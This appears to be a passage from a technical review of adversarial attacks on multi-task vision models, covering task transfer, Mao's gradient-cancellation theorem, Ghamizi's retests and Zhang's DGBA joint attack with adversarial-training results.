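Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to separating the effect of changing the task from that of changing the model. The target was a version of ALBEF that locates the object a phrase describes, and the attack was ETU, which alters only the image. The target's score fell from 51.2 to 48.5 when the perturbation came from CLIP, and to 45.5 when it came from a version of ALBEF that matches images with text. The change of task was the same in both cases, but the loss was about twice as large when the source was a related model. Zhang and colleagues kept the tasks fixed and changed which layers the tasks share. Examples built with their all-task attack had an ARP of 70% on the fully shared source model but only 25% on separate networks for the same three tasks. Both results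 suggest that the model matters a great deal, but neither measures the effect of changing the task.

Other studies are harder to interpret because the networks they compare differ in more than the task. *Cross-Task Attack* (2024) tests classification with networks trained on ImageNet and segmentation with networks trained on PASCAL VOC. Liu's table uses the same photographs and the same backbone design for both tasks, but even it does not isolate the effect of the task, because the extra training that produced DenseCLIP changed the backbone's weights.

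A cleaner experiment would start with images that carry labels for both tasks, such as the indoor scenes of the NYUv2 dataset, which have labels for segmentation and depth. The researcher takes a pretrained backbone, B1, and freezes it, which means keeping its weights fixed. They train two segmentation heads on it from different random starting weights, and one depth head. They then freeze a second backbone, B2, which has a different architecture but the same pretraining data, and train one head for each task on it. All the adversarial examples come from B1 with its first segmentation head, and every other combination receives the same altered images:

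| Target | What differs from the source |
|---|---|
| B1 with the second segmentation head | Head weights |
| B1 with the depth head | Head and task |
| B2 with a segmentation head | Head weights and backbone |
| B2 with a depth head | Head, task and backbone |

The first target is the baseline, because a new head has new weights even when the task stays the same. The drop in transfer from the first target to the second measures the effect of changing the task, and the drop from the first to the third measures the effect of changing the backbone. The fourth target is used to test whether the two effects add up. All the heads on B1 receive the same altered features, so any difference in damage between them must come from the heads.

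Damage to depth and damage to segmentation still need a common scale. One solution is to compare each target's damage with what a direct attack on that target achieves within the same budget, after subtracting the effect of random noise:

R = (D_transfer − D_noise) / (D_direct − D_noise)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the depth error on B1 rises by 5% with noise, 65% with the transferred examples and 205% with a direct attack. R is then 60/200, or 0.30. If segmentation on B2 loses 2%, 20% and 92% of its score in the same three conditions, R is 18/90, or 0.20. The attack would then transfer better to a new task than to a new backbone.

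The control noise must match the perturbation in both L-infinity and L2 norm. PGD does not change every pixel value by the full 8 levels, so noise that did would have a larger L2 norm. Shuffling the positions of the perturbation's values preserves both norms. Xie et al. similarly shuffled rows and columns. Shuffling also breaks up any smooth patterns, so a perturbation built for a different image is a useful second control.

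Clean scores matter because a frozen backbone may suit one task better than the other. If the depth head is already inaccurate without an attack, its error has less room to grow in relative terms, and the head may wrongly appear robust. Many real systems also fine-tune the backbone for each task. Repeating the experiment with fine-tuned backbones would show how much of the transfer remains when their weights differ.

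## Whether more tasks make a model harder to attack

An attacker who wants to disrupt several tasks at once must do it with a single small change to the image, and the changes needed for each task may conflict. In *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020) proved a theorem based on this intuition and argued that deep networks are vulnerable partly because they learn too few tasks. If they are right, a driving model that segments the scene and estimates depth should be harder to attack than one that only segments it.

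The paper claims that damaging all of a model's tasks at once is harder than damaging one of them, and that learning extra tasks protects each task individually, even against an attacker who targets only that task. The theorem supports only the first claim, because an attack on a single task follows only that task's gradient, and no other gradient can cancel it. The evidence for the second claim comes entirely from experiments.

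### How gradients cancel

Suppose a model has M tasks and the attacker maximises the average of their losses. For a very small change to the image, the loss rises in proportion to its gradient. With an L2 budget of ε, the largest possible rise is ε times the L2 norm of the gradient, which the attacker achieves by moving straight along it. Mao and colleagues therefore use the norm of the averaged gradient as their measure of vulnerability:

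R = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_M) / M

Here vᵢ is the gradient of task i. To see what the theorem implies, suppose that every gradient has the same norm g and every pair has the same correlation r, so that the product of any two different gradients is r · g². Squaring the sum gives M terms of size g² and M(M − 1) terms of size r · g²:

‖R‖² = [ M · g² + M(M − 1) · r · g² ] / M²

‖R‖ = g · √( [1 + (M − 1) · r] / M )

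The theorem itself is more general. It lets each pair of tasks have its own correlation, works with averages over many images, and assumes that the gradients average out to zero because training has finished. The simple version gives these values for the norm, as a multiple of g:

| Number of tasks | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 1 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 1 |

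If the gradients are unrelated, each new task makes the averaged loss harder to raise. With a correlation of 0.5, most of the benefit comes from the first few tasks, and the norm never falls below 0.71g, however many tasks are added. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that most computer vision tasks are correlated, so the r = 0 column shows an ideal case.

They first tested the idea on a single segmentation model, treating each output pixel as a separate task. They measured the norm of the joint gradient over random subsets of these pixels. The norm fell as they included more pixels, quickly at first and then more slowly, which they attribute to the correlation between neighbouring pixels. They think this decrease also explains why segmentation models are harder to fool than classifiers.

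### What cancellation costs the attacker

A lower average does not mean that any task is safe. The paper does not calculate the damage to each task, but this is easy to do with its linear model.

If four tasks have uncorrelated gradients of norm g, an attack of length ε on one task raises its loss by εg and leaves the other three unchanged. An attack on all four follows the sum of their gradients, which has norm 2g, so a step of length ε raises each loss by ε · g² / (2g), or half of εg.

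| Attack | Rise in the first task's loss | Rise in each other task's loss | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the first task only | εg | 0 | εg |
| Along the summed gradient | 0.5εg | 0.5εg | 2εg |

The joint attack does half as much damage to each of the four tasks as a dedicated attack would, but twice as much in total. An attacker who doubles the size of the perturbation does the full damage to all four. Cancellation therefore means that a common perturbation has to be larger, but it doesn't rule one out.

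The same holds for other numbers of tasks. When the gradients have equal norms and correlations, the values in the earlier table give the share of a dedicated attack's damage that a joint attack does to each task. Mao and colleagues remark that with infinitely many uncorrelated tasks, no adversarial example could fool them all. For a finite number, whether a joint attack succeeds depends on how much damage makes a task fail. If a quarter of a dedicated attack's damage is enough, one step can still defeat 16 uncorrelated tasks. That is often enough against undefended models. For example, Xie's tiny perturbations were enough to ruin a detector.

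The choice of norm also matters. The paper works out its theorem for L2 budgets, but its experiments use L-infinity budgets. Suppose an image has only two pixel values and each of two tasks depends on a different one, so their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and are uncorrelated. With an L2 budget of 1, the best joint step is (0.71, 0.71), which does 71% as much damage to each task as an attack on that task alone. With an L-infinity budget of 1, the attacker can move both values by 1 and do full damage to both tasks.

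The gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) are also uncorrelated, but here both tasks depend on both pixel values, and the gradients have opposite signs for the second. An L-infinity attack on one task alone can raise its loss by 2, whereas the best joint attack with equal effect on both losses raises each by only 1. Uncorrelated gradients may therefore give no protection under an L-infinity budget or may halve the damage, depending on whether the tasks rely on the same pixels.

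### Mao's experiments

Mao and colleagues tested whether an extra task protects the main one, using Taskonomy, a dataset of indoor scenes with labels for many tasks. They chose eleven tasks, including segmentation, two kinds of depth, surface normals (the direction each surface faces) and reconstruction of the input image. They paired each main task with each of the other ten, and compared the resulting 110 two-task models with eleven single-task models. They attacked only the main task, using 50 steps of PGD and changing each pixel value by at most 4 levels.

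By the paper's count, 90 of the 110 two-task models did better under attack than the corresponding single-task model. The average improvement across all 110 was 10.23%, but the gains were uneven. Improvements for the two depth tasks averaged about 23% each, and one of them had 59% less error under attack when the model also learned segmentation. The other nine tasks improved by an average of 7.4%, though image reconstruction got slightly worse on average.

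The way the researchers chose the models biases the figure of 90 upward. For each pair, they tried weights of 0.1 and 0.01 on the extra task's loss and kept whichever made the main task more robust. The single-task model had no such weight to choose. If the runs differed only by chance, the better of two would beat a third about two-thirds of the time, or in about 73 of 110 pairs. The observed 90 is still higher, but all ten models for a main task are compared with the same single-task model, so one unlucky training run could produce ten apparent improvements.

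The driving scenes of Cityscapes show how large the protection was in absolute terms. The budget was again 4 levels, and the attack targeted only segmentation:

| Tasks learned | mIoU, clean images | mIoU, 10 steps of PGD | mIoU, 100 steps of PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 48.58 | 13.04 | 10.15 |
| Segmentation and image reconstruction | 49.61 | 14.76 | 11.22 |

The single-task model lost 79% of its score and the two-task model lost 77%. The gap between them narrowed from 1.7 points to 1.1 as the attack took more steps. Learning a second task helped depth estimation slightly more. The depth error rose from 1.80 to 10.8 when the model learned depth alone, and from 1.79 to 9.69 when it also learned segmentation. The attack therefore still made the two-task model's error more than five times as large.

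Adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples as well as clean images, had a much larger effect. It raised the single-task model's score under the 100-step attack from 10.15 to 19.63, but lowered its score on clean images by nearly 7 points. Adding depth estimation to adversarial training raised the score under attack to 21.96. Some of this gain may come from additional training, because the multi-task procedure generated attacks on both the main task and the combination of tasks, and updated the model on both.

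The experiments in which the attacker targeted every task at once are closer to the theorem's setting. On Cityscapes, with a larger network, a joint attack on segmentation, depth and image reconstruction lowered the three-task model's segmentation score (mIoU) from 45.82 to 16.36. An attack on a segmentation-only model lowered its score from 44.77 to 15.75. Both scores fell by about 29 points. Under the linear model, three uncorrelated tasks with equal gradients would each suffer 42% less damage than a task attacked alone. This is only a rough check, because mIoU is not a loss and may respond differently, but the segmentation scores show little sign of cancellation. Depth fits the theory better, since its error rose by 3.9 in the three-task model and by 5.0 in the depth-only model.

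### A larger test

Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues re-examined these claims in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning* (AAAI 2022), the source of the relative task vulnerability measure. They evaluated 935 multi-task models on the same eleven Taskonomy tasks, each with one main task and at least one extra task. Their standard attack was 25 steps of PGD with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, twice the budget in Mao's single-task tests. They left out Cityscapes because, according to a preprint of the paper, datasets of this kind are less varied and models trained on them are vulnerable even to single-task attacks.

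They found that extra tasks did not reliably make models more robust. Mao's conclusions held under L2 attacks but not under L-infinity attacks, and the protection became unreliable at budgets above 4/255. Larger backbones did not help. When the attack targeted one task, 80% of the multi-task models with ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 backbones were more vulnerable than their single-task counterparts.

The results may depend on the norm largely because the attacks differ in strength. The paper gives the same budget, 8/255, for both norms. On a 224-by-224 colour image, the largest change allowed by the L2 budget is then roughly 400 times smaller, in L2 norm, than the largest change allowed by the L-infinity budget. Mao's theorem assumes very small changes, so it should work best under the weaker L2 attack. This would also fit the finding about larger budgets, and it means the 2022 results do not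 directly contradict Mao's single-task experiments, which used a budget of 4 levels.

The results for pairs of tasks are also more mixed than the paper's summary suggests. The following values are relative increases in the main task's error when the attack targeted only that task, so lower is better:

| Main task | Learned alone | Learned with one of four other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 0.82 | 0.86 to 0.97 |
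| Depth | 5.61 | 5.28 to 6.88 |
| Euclidean depth | 6.40 | 5.93 to 8.31 |
| Surface normals | 10.82 | 7.43 to 9.48 |
| Occlusion edges | 22.57 | 12.93 to 19.29 |

The extra task helped in 11 of these 20 pairs, including all eight for normals and edges, but hurt in every pair for segmentation. This contradicts the text's statement that no single-task model was more vulnerable than the multi-task models for the same task. The results support calling an extra task an unreliable defence, but not a generally useless or harmful one.

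### Adding a fragile task

To explain the mixed results, Ghamizi and colleagues define marginal vulnerability, which is how much the vulnerability of the joint loss changes when one more task joins the set under attack. They prove an upper limit for it. With equal weights, and with norms averaged over images, the limit is

increase ≤ ε · ( ‖v_new‖ + max ‖vᵢ‖ )

where v_new is the gradient of the added task and the maximum covers the tasks already in the set. They conclude that the number of tasks matters less than how fragile the new task is and how fragile the worst existing one is.

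An upper limit cannot show that an increase will occur, and this one is loose. If a second task has an uncorrelated gradient of the same norm g, the vulnerability actually falls by 0.29εg, while the limit would allow a rise of 2εg. The result is therefore compatible with Mao's theorem. For an averaged loss, the triangle inequality gives a tighter limit on the step from N tasks to N + 1:

increase ≤ ε · ( ‖v_new‖ − ‖R‖ ) / (N + 1)

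R is the joint gradient before the new task is added. A new task can increase the vulnerability only if its own gradient is larger than R, and the possible increase shrinks as the number of tasks, N, grows. If the first task's gradient has norm 1 and an uncorrelated second task's has norm 3, the averaged gradient has norm √10/2, or 1.58, so adding the second task makes the joint loss easier to raise. When Mao and colleagues added tasks one at a time, the joint gradient generally shrank, but it grew when they added depth. They attributed this increase to the unlimited range of depth values.

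Ghamizi and colleagues tested their explanation on models that had learned five tasks, by adding the tasks to the attack one at a time. Vulnerability often increased, and most of the increase came when they added segmentation. They took this as evidence that segmentation was the most vulnerable task. In the table above, however, segmentation has by far the smallest relative increase in error. The two measures probably disagree because the tasks' losses are in different units. The joint loss combines a cross-entropy loss for segmentation, which penalises low confidence in the correct class, with average absolute errors for the other tasks. A loss with larger values contributes more to the total, whether or not its task is more fragile.

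Their joint attacks show the effect of scale. When the attack targeted segmentation and depth together, it damaged segmentation almost as much as an attack on segmentation alone (0.85 against 0.86), while the damage to depth fell from 5.74 to 1.99. Unequal gradients produce the same kind of split in the linear model. If two gradients are uncorrelated and one is three times as large as the other, a joint step does 95% of the damage of a single-task step to the task with the larger gradient, and 32% to the other. A task can therefore look well protected because most of the perturbation went toward damaging a different task.

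### Task weights as a defence

If robustness depends on the scale of the losses, changing the task weights might improve it. Ghamizi and colleagues compared models trained with equal weights to models trained with Taskonomy's weights, which were tuned for accuracy on clean images. The tuned weights greatly reduced the damage from PGD.

They then tried two stronger attacks. Auto-PGD adjusts its step size and its momentum as it goes. Weighted gradient descent (WGD), which they designed themselves, changes how much each task's gradient counts at every step. These are some of the resulting increases in relative error:

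| Main task (extra task) | Attack | Equal weights | Tuned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth (segmentation) | PGD | 5.74 | 1.25 |
| | Auto-PGD | 17.17 | 18.27 |
| | WGD | 12.86 | 12.66 |
| Segmentation (depth) | PGD | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| | Auto-PGD | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| | WGD | 0.91 | 0.93 |

Tuned weights reduced the damage to depth estimation by almost four-fifths against PGD but made practically no difference against the other two attacks. Ghamizi and colleagues attribute the apparent protection to gradient masking, in which a model's gradients fail to lead an attack to nearby adversarial examples that a better search still finds.

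This result is also relevant to Mao's experiments, which used small weights for the extra tasks and chose those weights for robustness against PGD. Mao's tests on Cityscapes also included momentum and an attack aimed directly at the mIoU, and the two-task model kept its small advantage against both. But the tests did not include Auto-PGD, so part of the 10% average gain on Taskonomy might disappear under a better attack.

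WGD is harder to interpret than Auto-PGD. It compares each task's current loss with its loss at the start of the attack:

L̃ᵢ(t) = Lᵢ(t) / Lᵢ(0)

The weight of task i is the ratio L̃ᵢ(t) divided by its average over the tasks. This weighting is meant to make the attack also affect tasks that contribute little to the joint loss. As printed, however, the formula does the reverse and favours tasks that are already failing. If one task's loss has tripled and the other's has not changed, their weights are 1.5 and 0.5. The idea comes from GradNorm, a method for balancing tasks during training, where losses fall and a high ratio marks a task that is lagging behind. Losses rise in an attack, so the ratio would need to be inverted to serve the stated purpose.

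Balancing cannot explain all of WGD's strength either. With only one task, the weight is always 1, so WGD should reduce to PGD. Yet on the depth-only model, WGD increased the error by a factor of 13.57, compared with 5.61 for PGD. Some other difference between the attacks, perhaps the number or size of the steps, must account for this. The case against tuned weights does not depend on WGD, since Auto-PGD also defeats them.

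### Choosing the extra task

Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that the only workable way to gain robustness from extra tasks is to choose ones that are not very vulnerable. They report that for every main task, at least one extra task made the model less vulnerable to the stronger attacks. This is weak evidence because each main task was paired with four different extra tasks. Even if the extra tasks made no difference, at least one of the four two-task models would beat the single-task model about 80% of the time by chance. The claim also fails for occlusion edges under Auto-PGD, where the edges-only model had a vulnerability of 82 and the four two-task models with equal weights ranged from 135 to 172.

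Training every combination to find the best one takes a lot of compute, so the paper evaluates predictors that require less. Vulnerability after 50 of 150 rounds of training had a correlation of 0.55 with the final value. Vulnerability on a small ResNet-18 backbone had a correlation of 0.94 with vulnerability on ResNet-50, and performance on clean images had a correlation of 0.98 with robustness.

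The last two correlations are high, but they may mainly reflect differences between the main tasks. The paper's p-values imply about 25 data points, which matches the five-by-five grid of main and extra tasks. Occlusion edges are many times more vulnerable than segmentation whatever the extra task, so any predictor that captured this difference would show a high correlation. A designer usually knows the main task already and needs to choose which extra task to add. Testing whether the predictors help with that choice would require calculating the correlations separately for each main task.

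### Later work

Researchers have since combined extra tasks with adversarial training and tried them outside vision. *GAT* (2023) chooses auxiliary tasks to guide adversarial training. It reports 56.21% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, higher than eight other adversarial training methods. On CheXpert, a medical imaging dataset, it raised the area under the curve from 50%, no better than guessing, to 83%. *Hear No Evil* (Das and Chau, 2022) applied the idea to speech recognition. Neither result would show that tasks protect a model by cancelling each other's gradients, because an extra task can also change what the backbone learns.

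Researchers working on stronger joint attacks have been more sceptical. Zhang and colleagues note that Mao's claim concerns attacks on the sum of the losses, so a better way of combining gradients might overcome the protection. The journal version, *Attacking all tasks at once using adversarial examples* (2025), reports that sharing layers improves accuracy but also helps attacks spread between tasks. By contrast, Chen and colleagues (2026) call the positive effects of multi-task learning on robustness "quite well-explored".

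The effects of adding a task are not settled. A fair retest would train several single-task and multi-task models from different random starts, tune both kinds equally, and attack them with Auto-PGD at several budgets. It would also record which tasks fail on the same image, because Mao's theorem is about how hard it is to fool all tasks together, and neither side's experiments report how often that happens.

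## Attacks that combine the gradients of all tasks

Mao's theorem about cancelling gradients assumes that the attacker raises the average of the task losses, but an attacker can also combine the gradients in other ways. With white-box access, the attacker can compute one gradient per task but can move each pixel value in only one direction. Zhang and colleagues compare four rules for choosing that direction.

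A single-task attack follows one gradient and ignores the rest. Mao and colleagues point out that this can be enough, since a car that misreads the colour of a traffic light may crash even if its other outputs are right. The other three rules combine the gradients g₁ to g_N of the losses L₁ to L_N:

- Total adds the gradients and takes the sign of the sum, sign(Σ gᵢ).
- SignTotal takes the sign of each gradient before adding, sign(Σ sign(gᵢ)).
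- The Dynamic Gradient Balancing Attack (DGBA), which Zhang and colleagues designed, divides each gradient by its task's loss, sign(Σ gᵢ/Lᵢ).

Suppose the segmentation loss is 2 and its gradient at one pixel value is +10, while the depth loss is 0.05 and its gradient at the same pixel value is −0.6.

| Rule | Calculation | Pixel value moves |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation only | +10 | Up |
| Depth only | −0.6 | Down |
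| Total | 10 − 0.6 = +9.4 | Up |
| SignTotal | 1 − 1 = 0 | Not at all |
| DGBA | 10/2 − 0.6/0.05 = 5 − 12 = −7 | Down |

Total changes the pixel value in the same direction as the segmentation attack because the segmentation gradient is much larger. When one task's large gradient determines the direction of a joint attack, this is called gradient dominance. The difference in size may only reflect the choice of units. If the depth loss is an absolute error in metres, switching to centimetres multiplies both the loss and its gradient by 100. Total would then compute 10 − 60 = −50 and lower the pixel value. DGBA would still get −7 because the factor of 100 cancels.

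SignTotal is also unaffected by units, but it ignores the size of each task's gradient. If three tasks have divided gradients of +9, −1 and −1, SignTotal moves the value down because two of the three are negative. DGBA moves it up because the +9 is larger than the two negative gradients combined.

### What dividing by the loss does

Zhang and colleagues derive DGBA from the average relative rise in loss:

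(1/N) Σᵢ [ Lᵢ(x + δ) − Lᵢ(x) ] / Lᵢ(x)

For a small perturbation δ, the rise in each loss is roughly δ · gᵢ, so the whole expression is proportional to δ · Σ gᵢ/Lᵢ. Each pixel value contributes a separate term to this product, so the best perturbation moves every value by the full step, in the direction of the sign of Σ gᵢ/Lᵢ at that value. The paper presents this as an integer linear programme, but the solution is just this sign, and DGBA takes hardly any more computation than Total.

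An appendix estimates that the linear approximation is off by less than 0.4%. The calculation does not support this, because the second-order error contains a term for every pair of pixel values and the bound allows for only one per value. The approximation matters less in a multi-step attack, which recomputes the gradients at each step.

At each step, DGBA divides each task's gradient by that task's current loss, not its loss on the clean image. Since g/L is the gradient of log L, the attack increases the sum of the logarithms of the losses. Doubling any task's loss adds the same amount to this sum, whatever the starting value, and each further doubling takes a larger absolute rise. Suppose the depth loss in the example has grown from 0.05 to 0.5 while the gradients have stayed the same. DGBA's sum of scaled gradients is now 5 − 1.2 = +3.8, so the attack moves the pixel value up, which raises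 the segmentation loss instead. WGD, as printed, does the opposite. In Zhang's tests on NYUv2, DGBA did more damage than WGD at every budget and spread it more evenly across tasks.

Dividing each task's gradient by its loss can also create a bias, toward the task with the smallest loss. In the example, depth already outweighs segmentation by 12 to 5. If the depth loss were 0.005 and its gradient stayed the same, the ratio would be 120 to 5. This could easily happen with absolute-error losses, whose gradients need not shrink as predictions improve. It is less likely with the cross-entropy loss used for segmentation, because its gradient shrinks along with the loss when the model assigns high probability to the right class.

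### Dominance and conflict

Where all the tasks' gradients at a pixel have the same sign, every rule for combining them moves the pixel the same way, so their relative sizes matter only where the tasks conflict. Researchers disagree about whether the problem to fix is this conflict or the dominance of some tasks over others. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization* (2023) reports that the difficulty in its experiments was dominance, not conflict, and that standard multi-objective methods can fail because they set each task's weight from the strength of its gradient. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) concentrates on conflict. It finds that surrogate models with very similar gradients add little variety to an attack, while those with very different gradients interfere with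 each other. It therefore picks surrogates between these extremes and adjusts their gradients to agree better. It mainly attacks object detectors, but it also reports damage to segmentation and depth estimation when the attack includes those tasks.

Liu and colleagues ran into both problems when they attacked CLIP together with a model for a more detailed task, such as detection. Optimising the two losses jointly pulled the perturbation towards the detailed task and weakened its effect on CLIP. They got better results by attacking the detailed task first and then adding the CLIP perturbation. Perturbations built for the detailed task stayed more effective after later changes than those built for CLIP.

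Chen and colleagues ran into the scale problem in an attack that rewards outputs for being wrong and for agreeing with each other. They note that the loss with the larger scale may dominate unless the losses are suitably weighted. *GradNorm* (Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues, 2017) addresses the same problem in model training.

The attacker can also drop the sum and maximise the damage to whichever task is least affected. *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2019) develops this worst-case approach for attacks on several models, many images or many transformations of an image. It would suit the spammer who has to defeat two filters, because a large success against one cannot make up for failing against the other. But it is harder to solve than a sum, and when the tasks differ, the attacker still needs a common scale to decide which one is least affected.

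### Results on NYUv2 and Tiny-Taskonomy

Zhang and colleagues tested DGBA on two sets of indoor images. For NYUv2, which has three tasks (segmentation, depth and surface normals), they trained 25 models with a ResNet-34 backbone and 20 with the smaller MobileNetV2. Tiny-Taskonomy adds keypoints and edges, and they trained 15 ResNet-34 models on these five tasks. The backbone has five blocks. In some models all tasks share the whole backbone, in some each task has its own network, and in others the tasks share the early blocks and then branch apart.

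The table shows the average relative performance (ARP) for four of the NYUv2 models under PGD with a budget of 8 levels. A higher ARP means more damage.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Depth only | Total | SignTotal | DGBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 63.83 | 62.14 | 50.52 | 67.85 | 73.41 |
| First three blocks shared | 61.13 | 100.41 | 67.51 | 95.20 | 103.03 |
| First four blocks shared, fifth shared by two tasks | 34.39 | 119.52 | 59.28 | 98.39 | 106.54 |
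| Fully shared | 21.28 | 105.74 | 58.79 | 83.56 | 88.51 |

DGBA beats Total by a wide margin on all four. Most of the gain comes from removing the effect of scale, since SignTotal achieves over 80% of the gain on the fully shared model. The gap between SignTotal and DGBA is wider under Auto-PGD, where they score 88.10 and 108.57 on the same model. Some of that widening may come from a change to the loss that Auto-PGD monitors, which determines which image it keeps and when it changes its step size. The DGBA version monitors the relative loss summed over tasks.

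Total behaves much like an attack on segmentation alone, as one would expect if the segmentation gradient dominates. DGBA also improved Auto-SAGA, an attack designed for several independent networks, raising its ARP on the fully shared model from 112.56 to 119.22.

The paper's main table lists eight NYUv2 models. DGBA has the highest ARP on seven of them, but the depth-only attack did more damage on the fully shared model. DGBA does less well in the full results in the appendix, where the depth-only attack beats it on 9 of the 25 ResNet-34 models under PGD and on 10 under Auto-PGD.

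The ARP favours attacks that concentrate on depth, so this result does not mean that a depth-only attack is better at disrupting every task. The paper's breakdown by task shows that DGBA spreads its damage more evenly, but the paper does not report how often all three tasks fail on the same image.

Zhang and colleagues also compared DGBA with a weighted version of Total. They searched for the best weights in steps of 0.1, giving each task at least 0.1, and DGBA had the higher ARP in 49 of 50 comparisons. In 43 of the 50, the best weights were 0.1 for segmentation, 0.1 for normals and 0.8 for depth, the highest depth weight the search allowed. The 0.1 minimum excluded the depth-only attack, which has weights of 0, 0 and 1. On the fully shared model under PGD, the depth-only attack scored 105.74, while the best weighted attack scored 75.88. The search therefore does not show that DGBA beats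 the best fixed weights.

On Tiny-Taskonomy, DGBA had the highest ARP under PGD on 13 of the 15 models, all except the fully shared model and the separate networks. On the fully shared model, Total scored 231.08 and DGBA 196.07. The segmentation gradient alone scored 231.23, so adding the other four gradients made almost no difference.

Segmentation-only attacks score so highly on Tiny-Taskonomy because Zhang and colleagues compute the ARP there from the task losses instead of mIoU and pixel accuracy, which lets segmentation damage exceed 100%. This may also explain why Total can beat DGBA. Increasing a loss that is already high still raises the ARP, but DGBA shifts toward other tasks. DGBA's lower score could mean that its damage was more even, but the paper gives no breakdown by task for this model.

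### Whether sharing layers increases the damage

Zhang and colleagues conclude that sharing layers makes a model more vulnerable, and they suggest that attacks spread between tasks through the shared weights. Their evidence for this spread comes from the transfer ratio, which compares the damage to the other tasks with the damage to the task under attack. These are the ratios for six NYUv2 models under single-task Auto-PGD attacks:

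| Backbone blocks shared | Attack on segmentation | Attack on normals | Attack on depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.15 |

According to the paper's text, the ratio for depth rises from 0.08 to 0.15 between separate and fully shared networks. In the appendix, however, 0.08 is the value for the model with one shared block, so the rise is from 0.10 to 0.15. The increase for segmentation is much clearer.

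Since a ratio also rises when an attack does less damage to its own target, it helps to combine the ratios with the ARP of each attack, assuming that both come from the same runs. With three tasks, three times the ARP equals the damage to the attacked task multiplied by (1 + 2T), where T is the transfer ratio. This gives the following approximate figures:

| Attacked task | Damage to it, separate networks | Damage to it, fully shared | Average damage to other tasks, separate networks | Average damage to other tasks, fully shared |
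|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 89% | 88% | 2% | 41% |
| Normals | 53% | 101% | 9% | 54% |
| Depth | 189% | 308% | 19% | 46% |

The attacks do spread further in the fully shared model. An attack on segmentation damages segmentation equally in both models, but its average effect on the other tasks rises from 2% to 41% in the fully shared one. Direct attacks on depth and normals also do more damage in that model, and spread between tasks cannot explain this. One possible reason is that sharing made the model more accurate on clean images, which would inflate these relative figures.

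Total damage did not always increase with sharing. Under DGBA with Auto-PGD, the separate NYUv2 networks had the lowest ARP of the 25 models, at 87.58, but the fully shared model ranked fifteenth highest, at 108.57. The model with the highest ARP, 130.93, shares its first block among all three tasks and its next two blocks between two of them. It has 62.47 million parameters, almost as many as the separate networks.

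Which tasks share blocks also matters. In three of the models, a different pair of tasks shares the first two blocks and everything else is separate. All three have 63.60 million parameters, but their ARPs under the same attack were 93.73, 108.60 and 118.63. This spread is wider than the gap between the separate networks and the fully shared model, although some of it could be chance, since the paper does not report repeated training runs.

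On Tiny-Taskonomy, the overall pattern reverses. Under DGBA with Auto-PGD, the separate networks had the highest ARP of all 15 models (270.25), and the fully shared model had the lowest (192.85). The separate networks also had a higher ARP than the fully shared model under Total (279.28 against 226.97), so the reversal is not specific to DGBA. As on NYUv2, an attack on normals alone still did more damage to the fully shared model (76.06 against 23.21). Sharing may therefore help some single-task attacks spread to other tasks without making the model more vulnerable to an attack on all tasks.

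The models compared also differ in size. Each separate network has its own 21.28-million-parameter backbone, so together the separate networks have three times as many parameters as the fully shared model on NYUv2 and five times as many on Tiny-Taskonomy. Any difference in robustness could come from the shared model's lower capacity per task, from the sharing itself, or from differences in clean accuracy.

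Parameter count is also a poor measure of sharing, because the later blocks hold most of the parameters. Sharing the first three of the five blocks among all the NYUv2 tasks removes only 4% of the total. A better test would widen the shared backbone until it matched the separate networks in total size, then train several copies of each design and report their absolute errors along with the ARP.

Zhang and colleagues also built examples on the fully shared NYUv2 model and tested them on seven other models. DGBA had the highest ARP in 18 of 21 comparisons, but its ARP was much lower than in direct attacks. Under PGD, it ranged from 25.14 on the separate networks to 43.44 on the model whose first three blocks are shared. The paper lists 69.60 for the source model, but the appendix gives that figure for a budget of 4 levels. At the 8 levels used for the transferred examples, the source model's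 ARP is 88.51, so the attack weakens more in transfer than the paper's comparison suggests.

### Training against joint attacks

Adversarial training greatly reduced the damage from all these attacks. Zhang and colleagues retrained the fully shared NYUv2 model with a PGD-based method called friendly adversarial training, using examples from a different attack in each of five runs. They then attacked each model with PGD at 8 levels. The cost column gives the average relative loss of performance on clean images.

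| Attack used in training | ARP, depth-only attack | ARP, Total | ARP, DGBA | Cost on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 105.74 | 58.79 | 88.51 | – |
| Segmentation only | 16.70 | 19.41 | 19.92 | 16.53% |
| Normals only | 25.52 | 25.78 | 29.26 | 14.36% |
| Depth only | 14.12 | 18.48 | 20.31 | 13.75% |
| Total | 13.16 | 16.03 | 16.62 | 16.07% |
| DGBA | 12.76 | 15.98 | 16.64 | 15.98% |

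Training on DGBA examples lowered DGBA's ARP from 88.51 to 16.64, and training on Total examples lowered it to 16.62. So balancing the gradients gave a defender no measurable benefit over adding up the losses. Even training on examples that attack one task protected the others to some extent, perhaps because it changed the features that all three tasks use.

On these models, DGBA's lead over the strongest alternative is never more than 3.5 points. The paper reports that DGBA outperforms the other attacks by up to 18.65 points, which is its lead over the weakest attack on one model.

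Training with DGBA reduced performance on clean images, mostly in segmentation, where mIoU fell from 25.88 to 15.67. The absolute depth error rose from 0.55 to 0.67, and the average error in surface normals barely changed, from 17.28 to 17.54 degrees. The ARPs under attack don't include this loss, so a user who switched from the original model to the defended one would see both the loss on clean images and the loss from the attack.

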